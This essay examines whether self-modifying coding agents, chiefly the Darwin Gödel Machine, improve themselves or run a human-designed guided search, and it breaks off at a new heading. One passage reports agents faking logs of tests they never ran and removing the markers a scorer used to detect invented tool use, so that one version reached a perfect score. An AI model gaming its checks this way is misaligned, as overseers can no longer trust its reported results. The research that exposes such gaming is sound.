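# Self-modifying AI agents: self-improvement or guided search?

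## How a self-modifying agent works and what is disputed

A self-modifying AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks and can rewrite its own code. In some designs, it can also rewrite the code that does the rewriting. Developers usually call the result self-improvement. Critics describe these systems as human-designed search procedures in which an unchanging language model proposes candidate changes to the code. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, and understanding either aspect requires knowing which components of the system change during a run.

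The core of a self-modifying agent is a foundation model. This is a large neural network, usually a language model, that a company trains once on broad data and people then use for many tasks. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine how it responds. In the disputed systems, the weights stay the same while the agent changes, so the model is called frozen.

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) count a model as an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once. The harness (many papers write "scaffold") is everything that surrounds the model and keeps that loop running, including the prompts, the tools, the memory and the code that decides when to stop. All of it is ordinary text and program code,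 so a person can edit it, and so can an agent built to edit code.

The running example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI presented in 2025. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice, so they test each rewrite instead. They also keep many variants at once, an idea borrowed from biological evolution.

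### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

A run begins with a single, deliberately simple coding agent. It has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. In the main experiment, the agent uses a frozen model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The run lasts 80 iterations, each of which produces one new agent.

An iteration starts with the choice of a parent from the archive, the stored collection of earlier agent versions. An agent that solves a fraction $\alpha$ of its test tasks and already has $n$ working children gets the weight

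$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

and its chance of becoming the next parent is its share of the total weight. The first factor favours high scorers, and steeply: with no children yet, an agent at 50% has weight 0.5 and an agent at 20% has about 0.047. The second factor spreads the attempts around. Once the 50% agent has nine working children its weight is down to 0.05, and the two agents are about level. No agent short of a perfect score ever drops out of the draw.

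The next step is to diagnose what the parent does badly. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues write that the parent analyses its own test logs and proposes the next feature, but in an appendix they write that a different frozen model, OpenAI's o1, does this using a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. The prompt contains the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, the patch it produced, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. o1 is instructed to propose one general improvement, not one tailored to the failed task, as a GitHub issue (a ticket describing a bug or missing feature). The prompt also includes engineering advice, such as making tools work in any repository and avoiding endless loops in the agent's code. The researchers chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models they had, and they see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent do its own diagnosis.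 Including the private tests in the prompt clearly makes cheating possible, but the researchers inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no hard-coded answers.

The parent then receives the issue as a coding job on its own codebase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the edit using the parent's tools and prompts, and the edited copy is the child. The task agent is the part of a system that solves the tasks on which it is scored, and the improver is the part that proposes changes to the system. In the DGM, one program plays both roles, although the diagnosis, which contributes to the improver's role, comes from outside that program. In search terms, the frozen model working through the improver is the generator, the source of candidate changes.

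An evaluator, in this case a coding benchmark, then scores the child. Running 60 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from public code repositories, cost about $350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the testing goes in stages. The first 10 tasks check whether the child can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. If it solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive, it gets another 140.

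Finally, the child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, because an agent without that ability cannot produce children of its own. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the generated agents kept this ability. The child does not have to outscore its parent. (The Decoder's press summary, *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code*, says that only the best performers enter, which is stricter than the actual rule.) Its score matters later, when the next parents are drawn. In the lineage of the run's best agent, two children, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded both. The agents cannot edit the selection loop, which is the whole procedure that scores candidates, keeps some and chooses which to modify next.

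### What the runs produced

On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best one. On Polyglot, a set of mostly smaller programming exercises in six languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. Zhang and colleagues then ran both agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The full-benchmark scores are more trustworthy because most of those tasks played no part in choosing the best agent. Three runs on Polyglot gave similar results, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

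The SWE-bench figure calls for more caution because it rests on at most 200 tasks, all from three Python projects (Django, Sphinx and Astropy), and the scores on those tasks also guided the search. On the same 200 tasks, the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had checked by April 2025 solved 51.0%, also with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So the DGM took about two weeks and an estimated $22,000 to roughly match what human engineers had already achieved.

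These results are from 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones used, so the percentages don't show what coding agents can do now. The comparison within the run is still useful because the agents at 20% and 50% have identical weights and differ only in their harness.

Some of the edits changed the agent's tools, so that later agents could view a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file and replace one string instead of overwriting everything. Others changed the workflow, so that agents made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account when writing the next one, and had a foundation model pick the best. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's public account of the work, also lists a step that validates patches and a record of what the agent has already tried and why it failed. An engineer who watched the first agent overwrite an entire file to change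 one line would probably have thought of string replacement too. But no engineer wrote these changes, and it took testing during the run to show which ones helped.

### Why better coding is supposed to mean better self-modification

Zhang and colleagues claim more than improvement at tasks such as fixing Django bugs, which would be hard to dispute. They define self-improvement as the coding task of modifying the agent's own codebase. A higher benchmark score indicates better coding, and modifying a codebase takes coding skill, so an agent with a higher score should also be better at producing its own successor. A gain on the tasks (a first-order change) would then bring a gain in the improver (a second-order change), and no one would have to train or measure the improver separately.

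The paper describes the link between benchmark scores and the ability to self-modify as "a key assumption". Sakana AI is less careful and presents the link as a finding, saying that an agent that scores better on coding challenges "has also gotten better at improving itself".

The assumption looks sound for some edits and weaker for others. String replacement makes later changes less error-prone, whether the files belong to Django or to the agent itself. Making several patches and picking the best should help when a task has a right answer that hidden tests can check, but it is less clear what "best" means when the agent is adding a new feature to itself. Coding skill plays no part in the diagnosis, which is handled by o1 with a fixed prompt.

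*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, calls the fixed instruction step the bottleneck of the DGM. It also notes that the argument from coding skill to self-modification skill works only where the test tasks are coding tasks, since an agent that learned to write better poetry would not thereby get better at editing its code. Still, the original paper has some evidence for the argument, because a control run in which the first agent did all the editing ended with a lower score.

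### The two readings

The facts of the system are not in dispute. During a DGM run, the parts fare as follows.

| Part | In the DGM | Does the run change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The agent's Python code, tools and prompts | Yes |
| Improver | The same code, at work on itself | Yes, except for the diagnosis |
| Diagnosis | o1 with a prompt that the researchers wrote | No |
| Foundation model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (on Polyglot, o3-mini solves the tasks) | No |
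| Evaluator | SWE-bench or Polyglot | No |
| Selection loop | The formula for parents, the rule for the archive | No |

People who call this self-improvement point out that the program edits its own code. Halfway through a run, the editor may be a version that earlier iterations wrote, using tools that no human put there, and the code it writes may become the editor in a later iteration. They also argue that the measured improvement, 20% to 50%, must come from the code the run produced, because the weights did not change. They don't see the fixed parts as an objection, because every working system has some. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues give hardware, the execution environment and the objective as examples. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that recursive self-improvement "doesn't require a better model", because a frozen model can make progress by working on the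 harness around it, as long as a reliable test shows which changes worked.

On the opposing reading, the run is a guided search that people designed. A fixed model proposes changes and a fixed test scores them, and people built both. People also wrote the diagnosis prompt, the formula for choosing parents and the rule for the archive. The procedure of generating variants, scoring them and building on the promising ones is a familiar one. The ideas for better tools came from models whose training ended before the run began, which is a reason to expect a limit on how much the agent can improve. On this reading, the harness got better but did not improve itself, just as a wing profile does not improve itself when an engineer runs an optimiser on it.

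Sakana AI reports an episode that shows how heavily the method depends on its fixed test. In some cases an agent produced a fake log of passing unit tests that it had never run, and later treated the log as genuine. The researchers then set up a score that rewarded agents for not inventing tool use. Many of the resulting edits did address the problem, but some removed the markers that the scoring function used to detect invented tool use. One version that disabled the detector in this way achieved a perfect score. The researchers caught this because the archive preserves the history of every change. To the critic, the episode shows that the loop raises a score while people have to make sure that a higher score means improvement.

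The people who build these agents describe the process as both self-improvement and search, so their word choice doesn't settle the dispute. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), which aims to make such runs cheaper, describes recursive self-improvement as an agent's ability to modify its own source code for better future performance. The same introduction also calls it a "search process" that wastes too much money on evaluation.

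### What hangs on it

If a better improver writes a still better improver, gains can compound, and a slow start does not rule out faster progress later. But if a fixed generator is working against a fixed test, the run should collect the good ideas within the model's reach and then level off. Chen and colleagues organize their survey around a related distinction. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and they expect it to converge. Open-ended recursive self-improvement changes the system together with the criteria or machinery of improvement, has no fixed external anchor, and could in principle keep diverging. The DGM fits this scheme awkwardly because it rewrites part of its machinery while the benchmark stays fixed. The fixed benchmark puts it on the bounded side, where the survey also places nearly all of its 1,250 papers.

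The other consequence is that testing an AI model in only one harness can understate what it can do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored 20% in the DGM's starting harness, but the same weights could reach 50% in a better one. Zhang and colleagues also put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the starting harness and the best one from the run. Without any further search, it scored 19.0% in the first and 59.5% in the second. Somebody who compared the two models only in the starting harness would have concluded that the newer one was no better. The choice of harness matters whichever reading is right, but how long a test result stays valid depends on the reading. If harness gains level off soon, a tester who spends some effort on the harness will get close to the limit. If they compound, a result could soon be out of date even though the model has not changed.

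The builders of these systems disagree about how much to claim, and the claims sometimes vary within a single paper. *Hyperagents* extends the DGM so that the agent can also rewrite the procedure that decides what to change. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues offer a glimpse of systems that "continually improve their search for how to improve", which describes both self-improvement and search. In the introduction, they note that their experiments used finite benchmarks, frozen models and fixed evaluation, and state that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), by another group, describes Hyperagents and a similar system as "fully open-ended" without that caution.

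Other papers pair an ambitious title with a modest description of the system. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) describes its system as "bounded" because the base model, the evaluator and the optimiser that rewrites the harness are all fixed. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), language-model agents likewise rewrite harness code while the weights and the benchmarks' verifiers stay frozen.

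In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reviewed 114 studies in this area and found that 90 describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. They distinguish two kinds of claim that the label conflates. A product claim is that the final system is better than the first one. A process claim is about how the improvement happens, for instance that a later improver produces better successors than an earlier one. Showing that a system can edit its improver does not establish a process claim, since, they write, "an editable improver is not necessarily a more effective one". The DGM's rise from 20% to 50% is a product result, but most of the dispute is about the process.

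## What counts as self-improvement, and where the self ends

Researchers define self-improvement in different ways. The oldest idea doesn't require a machine to edit itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, which could then design even better ones, in what he called an intelligence explosion. A machine that designs a separate successor and then shuts down permanently would fit that description.

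Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI", an idea from the 2000s, sets a stricter standard. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, a different group from the DGM's, summarise it in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026): the system must expand its capacity to improve, not just perform better at tasks. They also report three levels that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy set out in 2015. At the first, a program modifies itself without getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do. At the second, it improves within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns. At the third, it gets better at improving, which could in principle continue without limit. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang place virtually all present-day agents at the second level and know of no deployed system that has convincingly passed it.

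### The line in current surveys

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, defines self-improvement as an update to the model's weights or the harness that the system itself brings about. This definition is broad enough to include an agent that adds a line to its memory file. The survey's history chapter is stricter, reserving "true self-improvement" for systems that inspect and rewrite their own logic, heuristics or learning algorithms. It therefore counts Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which learned from feedback under a fixed rule, as only a learning system. It gives a mixed verdict on EURISKO, a 1980s program that did rewrite its own heuristics, because the user had to interpret the output and prune the bad heuristics by hand. It is hard to see why adding to a memory file should count as self-improvement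 if the checkers program's learning does not.

A sharper question appears in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026): does a change that the system keeps alter how it produces the next improvement? Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, turn roughly this question into equations. They split a learning system into a policy $h$, which does the tasks, an inductive bias $B$, which covers the choices that govern how the policy gets revised, and a function $\mathcal{U}$ that revises $B$. One cycle is

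$$h' = \mathcal{A}_B(h, E), \qquad (B', \mathcal{U}') = \mathcal{U}(B, h', F)$$

where a prime marks the updated version, $\mathcal{A}_B$ is the learning process under the bias $B$, $E$ is new experience, and $F$ is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement. What makes the process recursive is that $\mathcal{U}$ produces its own successor $\mathcal{U}'$ along with the new bias, and the next cycle uses that successor.

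Their example is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. If it adds an instruction to run tests to its own prompt and keeps the instruction, it has changed $h$. If it changes the rule that picks its training examples so that more of them show missed tests, it has changed $B$. It has changed $\mathcal{U}$ only if it replaces the procedure that adjusts such rules and then uses the new procedure in later cycles. Promptbreeder, a 2023 system that evolves task prompts along with the "mutation prompts" that rewrite them, falls short of this standard because the procedure that revises the mutation prompts stays fixed.

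The DGM is hard to place in this scheme. Its code does the tasks, which makes it part of $h$. The same code edits the agent, which looks like the role of $B$, and since it also edits its own editing tools, it arguably fills part of the role of $\mathcal{U}$. Pu and colleagues allow modules to have several roles and want researchers to identify the effect of each role separately. That requires an experiment, because reading the code can't separate the effects.

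Their definition also requires only "the aim of sustained gains", so a system that revised $\mathcal{U}$ and got worse at revising would still count. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Duan and colleagues call recursion structural when an inherited revision controls a later round, and effective when that revision also produces better successors at a comparable budget. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) has stricter requirements for its top level of recursion. The improved improver has to revise itself, and the result has to beat both the improver it came from and a revision made without the knowledge gained along the way.

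Definitions also differ on how much humans can be involved. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) looks for "improvement autonomy", the ability to improve without humans driving the loop, and treats a human's final choice of which update to adopt as a sign that robots still lack it. Pu and colleagues' definition allows human approval. This is reasonable, because who approves a change is a separate question from whether it makes the next change better, but their definition also includes systems in which a person does much of the selecting.

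### How loosely people use the term

A lot of current work uses the label for much less. Chen and colleagues count any system that helps to produce a better version of itself "or of its own outputs", which includes a model that redrafts an email. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, apply recursive self-improvement on a larger scale, to AI that speeds up AI research in general, even if it doesn't change its own code. One of their examples is a model that creates better training data for the next generation of models.

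The usage that matters most here lies between these. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) observes that people who build software agents now use the term for loops that improve an external artifact while the model stays frozen. In the paper's own system, which is of this kind, a language model writes a program for a robot arm, runs it in simulation, reads what went wrong and writes the next version. The model's weights, prompts, tools and diagnostic procedure never change during a run. The system's name includes "RSI", but the paper specifies that the recursion is "over the artifact, not over the author".

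Bai and colleagues also tested whether this kind of recursion helps. In all 8 controlled campaigns, a session that inherited the previous version and its test evidence produced a better program than a session that rewrote it from scratch (p = 0.004). Most of the gap came from having the previous version to build on. When the amount of selection was matched, repairing the previous version beat the best of several fresh attempts in only 5 of the 8 campaigns. So a process can gain from building on its own past results even though the part that does the improving stays the same. Anyone who wants "self-improvement" to mean more than this has to specify what counts as the self.

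### Four places to draw the boundary

The table applies four candidate boundaries to a DGM run.

| The self is | What changes | What changes it | What stays fixed inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing | Nothing | All of it |
| The weights and the harness | The harness | The harness's own code, working through the frozen model, after a diagnosis from outside | The weights |
| The whole loop, with archive and evaluator | The harness and the contents of the archive | The loop | The weights, the diagnosis prompt, the benchmark, the selection rules |
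| The loop and its developers | The harness and archive during a run, potentially anything between runs | The loop and the people | Nothing in principle |

If the self is the model's weights, Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly did not improve itself, and the DGM's builders never claimed that it did.

Most of the literature counts both the weights and the scaffold as part of the self. Ren and colleagues define an agent as a foundation model coupled to its scaffold, and *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) represents the system as a pair $(W, C)$ of frozen weights and mutable code. By this definition, the DGM's agent does change, and its own code produces much of that change. The process also depends on the outside diagnosis, the benchmark and the selection formula.

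If the self is the whole loop, all of that help comes from inside it. Nothing outside the loop decides anything during a run, so the word "self" is fully accurate. But more of this self stays fixed, and the individual agents are only parts of it. The archive improves in the sense that it comes to hold better agents, but the rules for using it are the same at iteration 80 as at iteration 1.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the widest boundary. It models an "AI–R&D system" that may include human researchers, so the system can change even the parts that are fixed for the agent. Researchers built Hyperagents to let the agent rewrite the DGM's fixed instruction step, and by this definition their work counts as a round of self-improvement. But the definition is so broad that it also covers every research programme that learns from its mistakes, with or without AI.

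Widening the boundary of the self from the agent to the whole loop brings more of the causes of change inside it but lowers the share of the self that changes. Builders tend to speak of the agent when they describe what changed and of the loop when they describe what caused the change. Each statement is true for its own boundary, but together they suggest a system that is both wholly self-driven and wholly open to revision, and the DGM is neither. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe a related trade-off for designers. Putting a language model inside the self-modifying program makes the program more flexible but also more complex. Leaving the model in the environment keeps the program small but limits how far it can adapt.

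### Ashby's argument that no machine reorganises itself

An argument much older than language models could make it pointless to ask what counts as self-improvement. In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, W. Ross Ashby (1962), a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, asked whether a machine can change its own organisation from bad to good. The online reading guide *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* describes as remarkable that a paper with this title concludes that there is really no such thing as self-organisation. In modern notation, the argument runs as follows.

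1. A machine has a set of possible states and a rule $f$ that fixes what comes next, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t)$.
2. Its organisation is the rule, and not whatever state it happens to be in.
3. The rule turns states into other states. Nothing that happens to a state alters the rule.
4. So if the machine seems to switch from rule $f$ to rule $g$, some further variable $\alpha$ must determine which of them applies, and $\alpha$ is not part of $s$.
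5. Either something outside the machine moves $\alpha$, and then the machine did not reorganise itself, or $\alpha$ belongs to a larger machine with states $(s, \alpha)$, and that machine follows a single rule that never changes.

Ashby therefore concluded that "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense," as quoted in *More on self-organisation varieties*. He allowed that a machine coupled to another machine can appear self-organising, as a part within the whole. Ashby's homeostat, a device that rewired itself until it was stable, worked like this. Jeffrey Goldstein, who introduced a 2004 reprint of Ashby's paper, attributes its behaviour to an upper level that reorganised the lower one by making random changes, not to any innate tendency to change. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster had similarly argued in 1960 that only organisms and their environments together organise themselves,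 according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*.

The same argument applies to software, with the interpreter (the program that reads and runs code) in place of the rule. The DGM's agent is a set of Python files. The Python interpreter reads these files as text and processes them the same way at iteration 80 as at iteration 1. The language model is also frozen, though its output is partly random. On this view, the system is a fixed procedure acting on changing data, although its builders describe it as a program rewriting itself.

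Letting the program rewrite its interpreter as well doesn't expand what it can compute, because something has to run the new interpreter. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves that self-modification adds nothing to the set of problems a system could in principle decide exactly, as long as an ordinary computation with the resources the system started from can carry out the changes. The theorem covers the complete process, including interpreters and evaluators that change along the way. The paper rightly separates this result from how autonomous a system is and how effective its revisions are. A program that replaces a slow sorting method with a fast one computes the same function as before, but it may finish in a second instead of a week.

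### Does the argument prove too much?

The obvious reply is that people would fail the test too. If physics fixes how a brain changes, then a student who works out how to study better has only moved from one state to another under an unchanging law. Ashby had little reason to object to this comparison, since his *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947) presented the nervous system as the case at issue because there was much evidence that it is strictly determinate and also that it reorganises itself.

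Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the standard theoretical model of a self-improving program, would also fail. In Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's formal account, it has a hardwired transition function $F$ that maps the machine's state and the environment's state to the machine's next state. The software is part of the machine's state. The machine can rewrite that software, including the part that searches for proofs, but it can never change $F$.

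A critic could accept all this and hold that nothing has ever improved itself. That position is consistent, but it is useless for the dispute about the DGM because it applies equally to everything else. Even training a network would not count as self-improvement, since a training run changes numbers under a fixed rule of arithmetic. I think the argument is valid, but only if "organisation" means the ultimate law of the whole system. Hardly anybody who talks about self-improvement means that. They mean the habits, methods or code that govern how one part behaves, and Ashby's premises allow a part to change those.

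A better version of the objection concerns what the fixed part contributes. The Gödel machine's $F$, like a bare processor, runs any software and contains no knowledge about which rewrites are good. That knowledge is in the axioms and the proof searcher, which the machine can rewrite. In the DGM, much of it is in the frozen model, which no agent can rewrite. So the critic needs a premise that Ashby's argument doesn't provide, namely that a fixed part disqualifies a system when it supplies the ideas. This premise would also seem to count against people, because they are born with ways of learning that they mostly can't change and that contribute a great deal to what they later work out.

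### A theorem about self-description

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang ask what a program must contain to be able to change any part of itself. Their model is the quine, a program that prints its own source code. A quine holds a template and instructions for filling the template in with itself, because a full copy of its text would need to hold another copy, and so on.

The theorem concerns "complete directed self-modification". A system has this ability if it can work out and make an edit that writes any given content into any region of its source, leaves the rest unchanged, and preserves the ability itself. The theorem assumes that the system is self-contained, so nobody gives it its own code from outside, and that its changes are directed, so it computes each edit from the data it has. The second assumption rules out random mutation and edits by someone else. The system may still receive a reward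 from outside.

The proof starts with a request for the empty edit, which changes nothing. The successor the system writes must match its present source symbol for symbol, so the system must be able to produce its whole source. A finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself as a smaller part, and by assumption no copy comes from outside. The system must therefore store a compressed description of its working body and the machinery to expand it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that complete directed self-modification and this quine-like structure are equivalent.

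The result is narrower than it sounds because the step with the empty edit assumes that a program changes by writing out its successor in full. An agent that replaces one string in one file leaves the other files unchanged, and it can make the empty edit by doing nothing. Taken literally, the definition is also too strong, since a system that overwrites its own editing code with nonsense can't go on editing. The ability it defines has little to do with improvement. The companion theorem, that a program of this kind can reach any source code, relies on a program that steps through every possible string in order and an evaluator that accepts everything.

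The first assumption already fails for the DGM. The agent gets its files from the operating system and never sees the model's weights. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang would regard such a system as still tied to outside support. They argue that the self-description has to cover whatever unit is meant to keep improving, which for an agent includes the model as well as the harness. They therefore call the Gödel Agent's self-modification partial, because it rewrites its own code but leaves its model unchanged. The same is true of the DGM. But the theorem takes the boundary of the self as given, so it can't be used to decide where that boundary belongs. Partial self-modification may still be self-improvement, since people can improve themselves without a full description of their own brains.

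### What the next round runs on

The stricter definitions give a more practical way to find the boundary. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) bases the distinction on whether later learning uses a component of the learning process that the system has revised and kept. Applied to the self, this means that a part belongs to the self if the next round of change uses it.

In the DGM, the next round runs on the chosen parent's code, the frozen model, o1 with its prompt, and the selection loop, so all of them are part of the self by this criterion. Critics can then no longer treat the frozen model as something external that does the agent's work, and builders have to admit that most of the self never changes. The criterion is only useful if it also works for less convenient cases.

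An agent's code can be part of the self even when one model edits the agent and another runs it. On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the editing while o3-mini solved the tasks, but the edited code also carried out later edits, so it counts as part of the self. The robot program of Bai and colleagues does not count, because the next round starts from the program but the program never edits anything. "Runs on" therefore has to mean more than "starts from". Otherwise, any draft a writer revises would count as part of the writer.

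No individual agent in the DGM improves itself, because each edits a copy. The parent goes into the archive unchanged, and the child is a new program. This matters less than it seems, because editing in place has much the same result. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang show that a program that keeps running while it changes can't replace the instruction it is executing with an arbitrary one. Their safe procedure installs the new engine beside the old one, hands over control, and only then overwrites the old one. In both cases, only the lineage persists. Oddly, the criterion excludes from the improving self any child that never becomes a parent, however well it scores, and nobody can tell at the time of the edit which children those will be.

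A surgeon who removes his own appendix changes himself, but his next operation does not run on his appendix, so the criterion puts it outside the self. That is absurd as an account of what "self" means. If he corrected a tremor in his hand, the next operation would run on the steadier hand. The criterion therefore picks out the improver, which is only part of the self. That is arguably the part in dispute, since a DGM edit that helps only with Django bugs is like removing the appendix, and one that makes all editing more reliable is like steadying the hand. The surgeon's next operation does depend on his appendix in a weak sense, because he can't operate again if appendicitis kills him. To exclude mere preconditions like this, one has to ask whether the change makes the next round go differently, and better, than it would have gone with the old part still working.

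A research group counts as self-improving because it trains students, builds instruments and drops methods that failed, and its next project builds on these changes, even if no member works on improving themselves. An AI company counts for the same reason. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while the choice of research direction remained a bottleneck. Some of that code presumably helps build later versions of Claude, but that work also depends on the people who choose the research direction, so the self that improves is the company. Saying that the AI improves itself credits one part with the work of the whole, which is more misleading the more the other parts still contribute.

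## Whether being a search rules out being self-improvement

Wherever one draws the boundary of the self, a critic can object that the process inside it is only a search. People look for lost keys without getting better at looking, and on this view the DGM looks for good agent code similarly. The objection requires an exact definition of "search", because in a loose sense any process that finds an answer by trying things out is a search.

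### The parts of a search

In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976), two founders of artificial intelligence research, described problem solving as generating possible solutions one after another until one passes the test that defines the problem. Spelled out, a search has four parts:

- a space of candidates
- a generator, which starts from a candidate $c$ and produces a new one $c'$ with probability $q(c' \mid c)$
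- an evaluator, which scores the new candidate
- a rule that uses the scores so far to decide what to keep and where to start next

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) uses nearly the same parts: a space of candidates, a probability distribution over them that he calls the bias, and a procedure that creates and tests them. In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) fit several prompt-rewriting methods into one template of this kind and say that self-improvement loops share its structure.

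A search is blind if neither knowledge of the problem nor earlier scores influence what it tries. Trying every code on a four-digit lock from 0000 to 9999 is blind. A search is guided if knowledge or scores do influence it, as when a thief tries the owner's birthday first. It is adaptive if its results change the generator, so that it makes different proposals than before from the same starting point. For example, a thief might notice after opening thirty locks that most owners pick a year of birth, and then try years first on every new lock.

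In the DGM, the candidates are all possible Python codebases, which Zhang and colleagues equate with all computable algorithms. The generator is the parent's code with its frozen models, the evaluator is the benchmark, and the rule consists of the formula for choosing parents and the archive's admission test. Both the models' knowledge of programming and the scores guide this search.

The DGM also has the form of an adaptive search if the editor is kept separate from the code it edits. Let $q_a(c' \mid c)$ be the probability that editor $a$, working on codebase $c$, produces $c'$. The generator $q_a$ then changes whenever a new parent takes over the editing. In the control run where the first agent did all the editing, $a$ stayed the same and only $c$ varied. Because the editor and the codebase are the same program in the DGM, so that $a = c$, one can also argue as Ashby did that a single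 fixed rule assigns every parent a distribution over its possible children, and that nothing adapts. Having the form of an adaptive search does not establish that the DGM's later editors are any better than the first one when both work on the same code.

### The deflationary argument

The critic's case, which one can call deflationary because it aims to cut a large claim down to a small one, runs like this.

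1. The system only generates candidates and tests them.
2. Its generator and its evaluator are fixed.
3. Such a process can only find what was already within its reach.
4. Self-improvement requires more than finding what was already within reach.
5. So the system is only searching, and does not improve itself.

The DGM does generate and test, but Newell and Simon thought a system could do this intelligently. On their account, a system with some control over the order of its attempts is intelligent to the extent that it makes real solutions appear early. A chess master and a beginner both search, in that they consider moves and reject most of them. They differ largely in which moves occur to them in the first place, and calling both of them searchers leaves that out.

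Agents can also improve with much less testing. In *SelfSearch* (2026), an agent modifies its own implementation using records of earlier self-improvement episodes, without task scores to guide the run. After ten generations, the agents still did better on average than the starting agents, with two model settings and on three benchmarks. One harness that cost $4.03 to find solved 82.0% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. That matched the best of nine harnesses in a public comparison. Because the run had no benchmark scores, selection by score can't explain the gain, so more of the credit has to go to the proposed changes.

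The claim that the generator and the evaluator are fixed is half right about the DGM. The benchmark and the weights stay fixed, but the weights are only part of the generator, and they propose different things when the text and tools around them differ. Acharya and colleagues measured a small case of this. They had a frozen model write new prompts for a sentiment-rating task and kept the best of up to 15. When the model also received a written critique of how the old prompt had done, the winning prompt scored 1.2 to 1.7 points higher, however many proposals they drew. (The confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence is that the gap always has the same sign.)

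The criticism applies better to systems whose improver is fixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code that improves an agent's prompts is usually written by human researchers and stays the same while the agent learns, which limits how the prompts can improve. The premise that the improver is fixed is false for the DGM and Hyperagents, at least as a claim about what can change.

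"Within reach" can mean possible or likely. A language model that samples its words gives some tiny probability to almost any text, including the code of an agent far better than anyone has written. In the first sense, the DGM can only find what was within reach, but the same is true of random typing, so the premise excludes almost nothing. In practice, whether the DGM finds a candidate depends on how likely the model is to write it and how many attempts the budget allows.

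The Gödel machine's proof search shows how much the two meanings of "within reach" can differ. Its candidates are small programs that write proofs. In Schmidhuber's design, a program of $l$ instructions, drawn from a set of $K$, can start with the probability $P = K^{-l}$, and the machine divides its running time among the programs roughly in proportion to $P$. A program that needs $f$ steps to finish its proof therefore succeeds after roughly $f/P$ steps of total search. With ten possible instructions and a program 20 instructions long, $P$ is $10^{-20}$. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the search takes about 3,000 years for every step the program itself needs. If the machine changes its probabilities so that the same program has $P = 10^{-10}$, the search takes ten seconds per step, although it could eventually find the program in both cases.

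There may well be good agent designs that a given frozen model would practically never propose, whatever harness surrounds it. Zhang and colleagues accept that the model's capabilities limit the DGM. But the speed at which the process finds designs within that limit could still change a lot.

The remaining premise, that self-improvement requires more than search, doesn't hold under some definitions. Ren and colleagues even allow an external optimisation procedure to carry out the update. Genewein and colleagues use "self" in "recursive self-improvement" in a purely structural sense, and suggest that "auto-improvement" would do equally well. They count FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as a concrete form of algorithmic self-improvement, though both are clearly searches in which a language model proposes programs and a scoring function picks among them.

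A critic can reasonably find these definitions too generous and insist that the improver itself has to get better. That is a good standard, but an adaptive search could meet it. To rule out self-improvement, the critic therefore has to show that this particular generator is no better at the end of the run than at the start, which doesn't follow from the fact that the system generates and tests.

### Searches that change how they search

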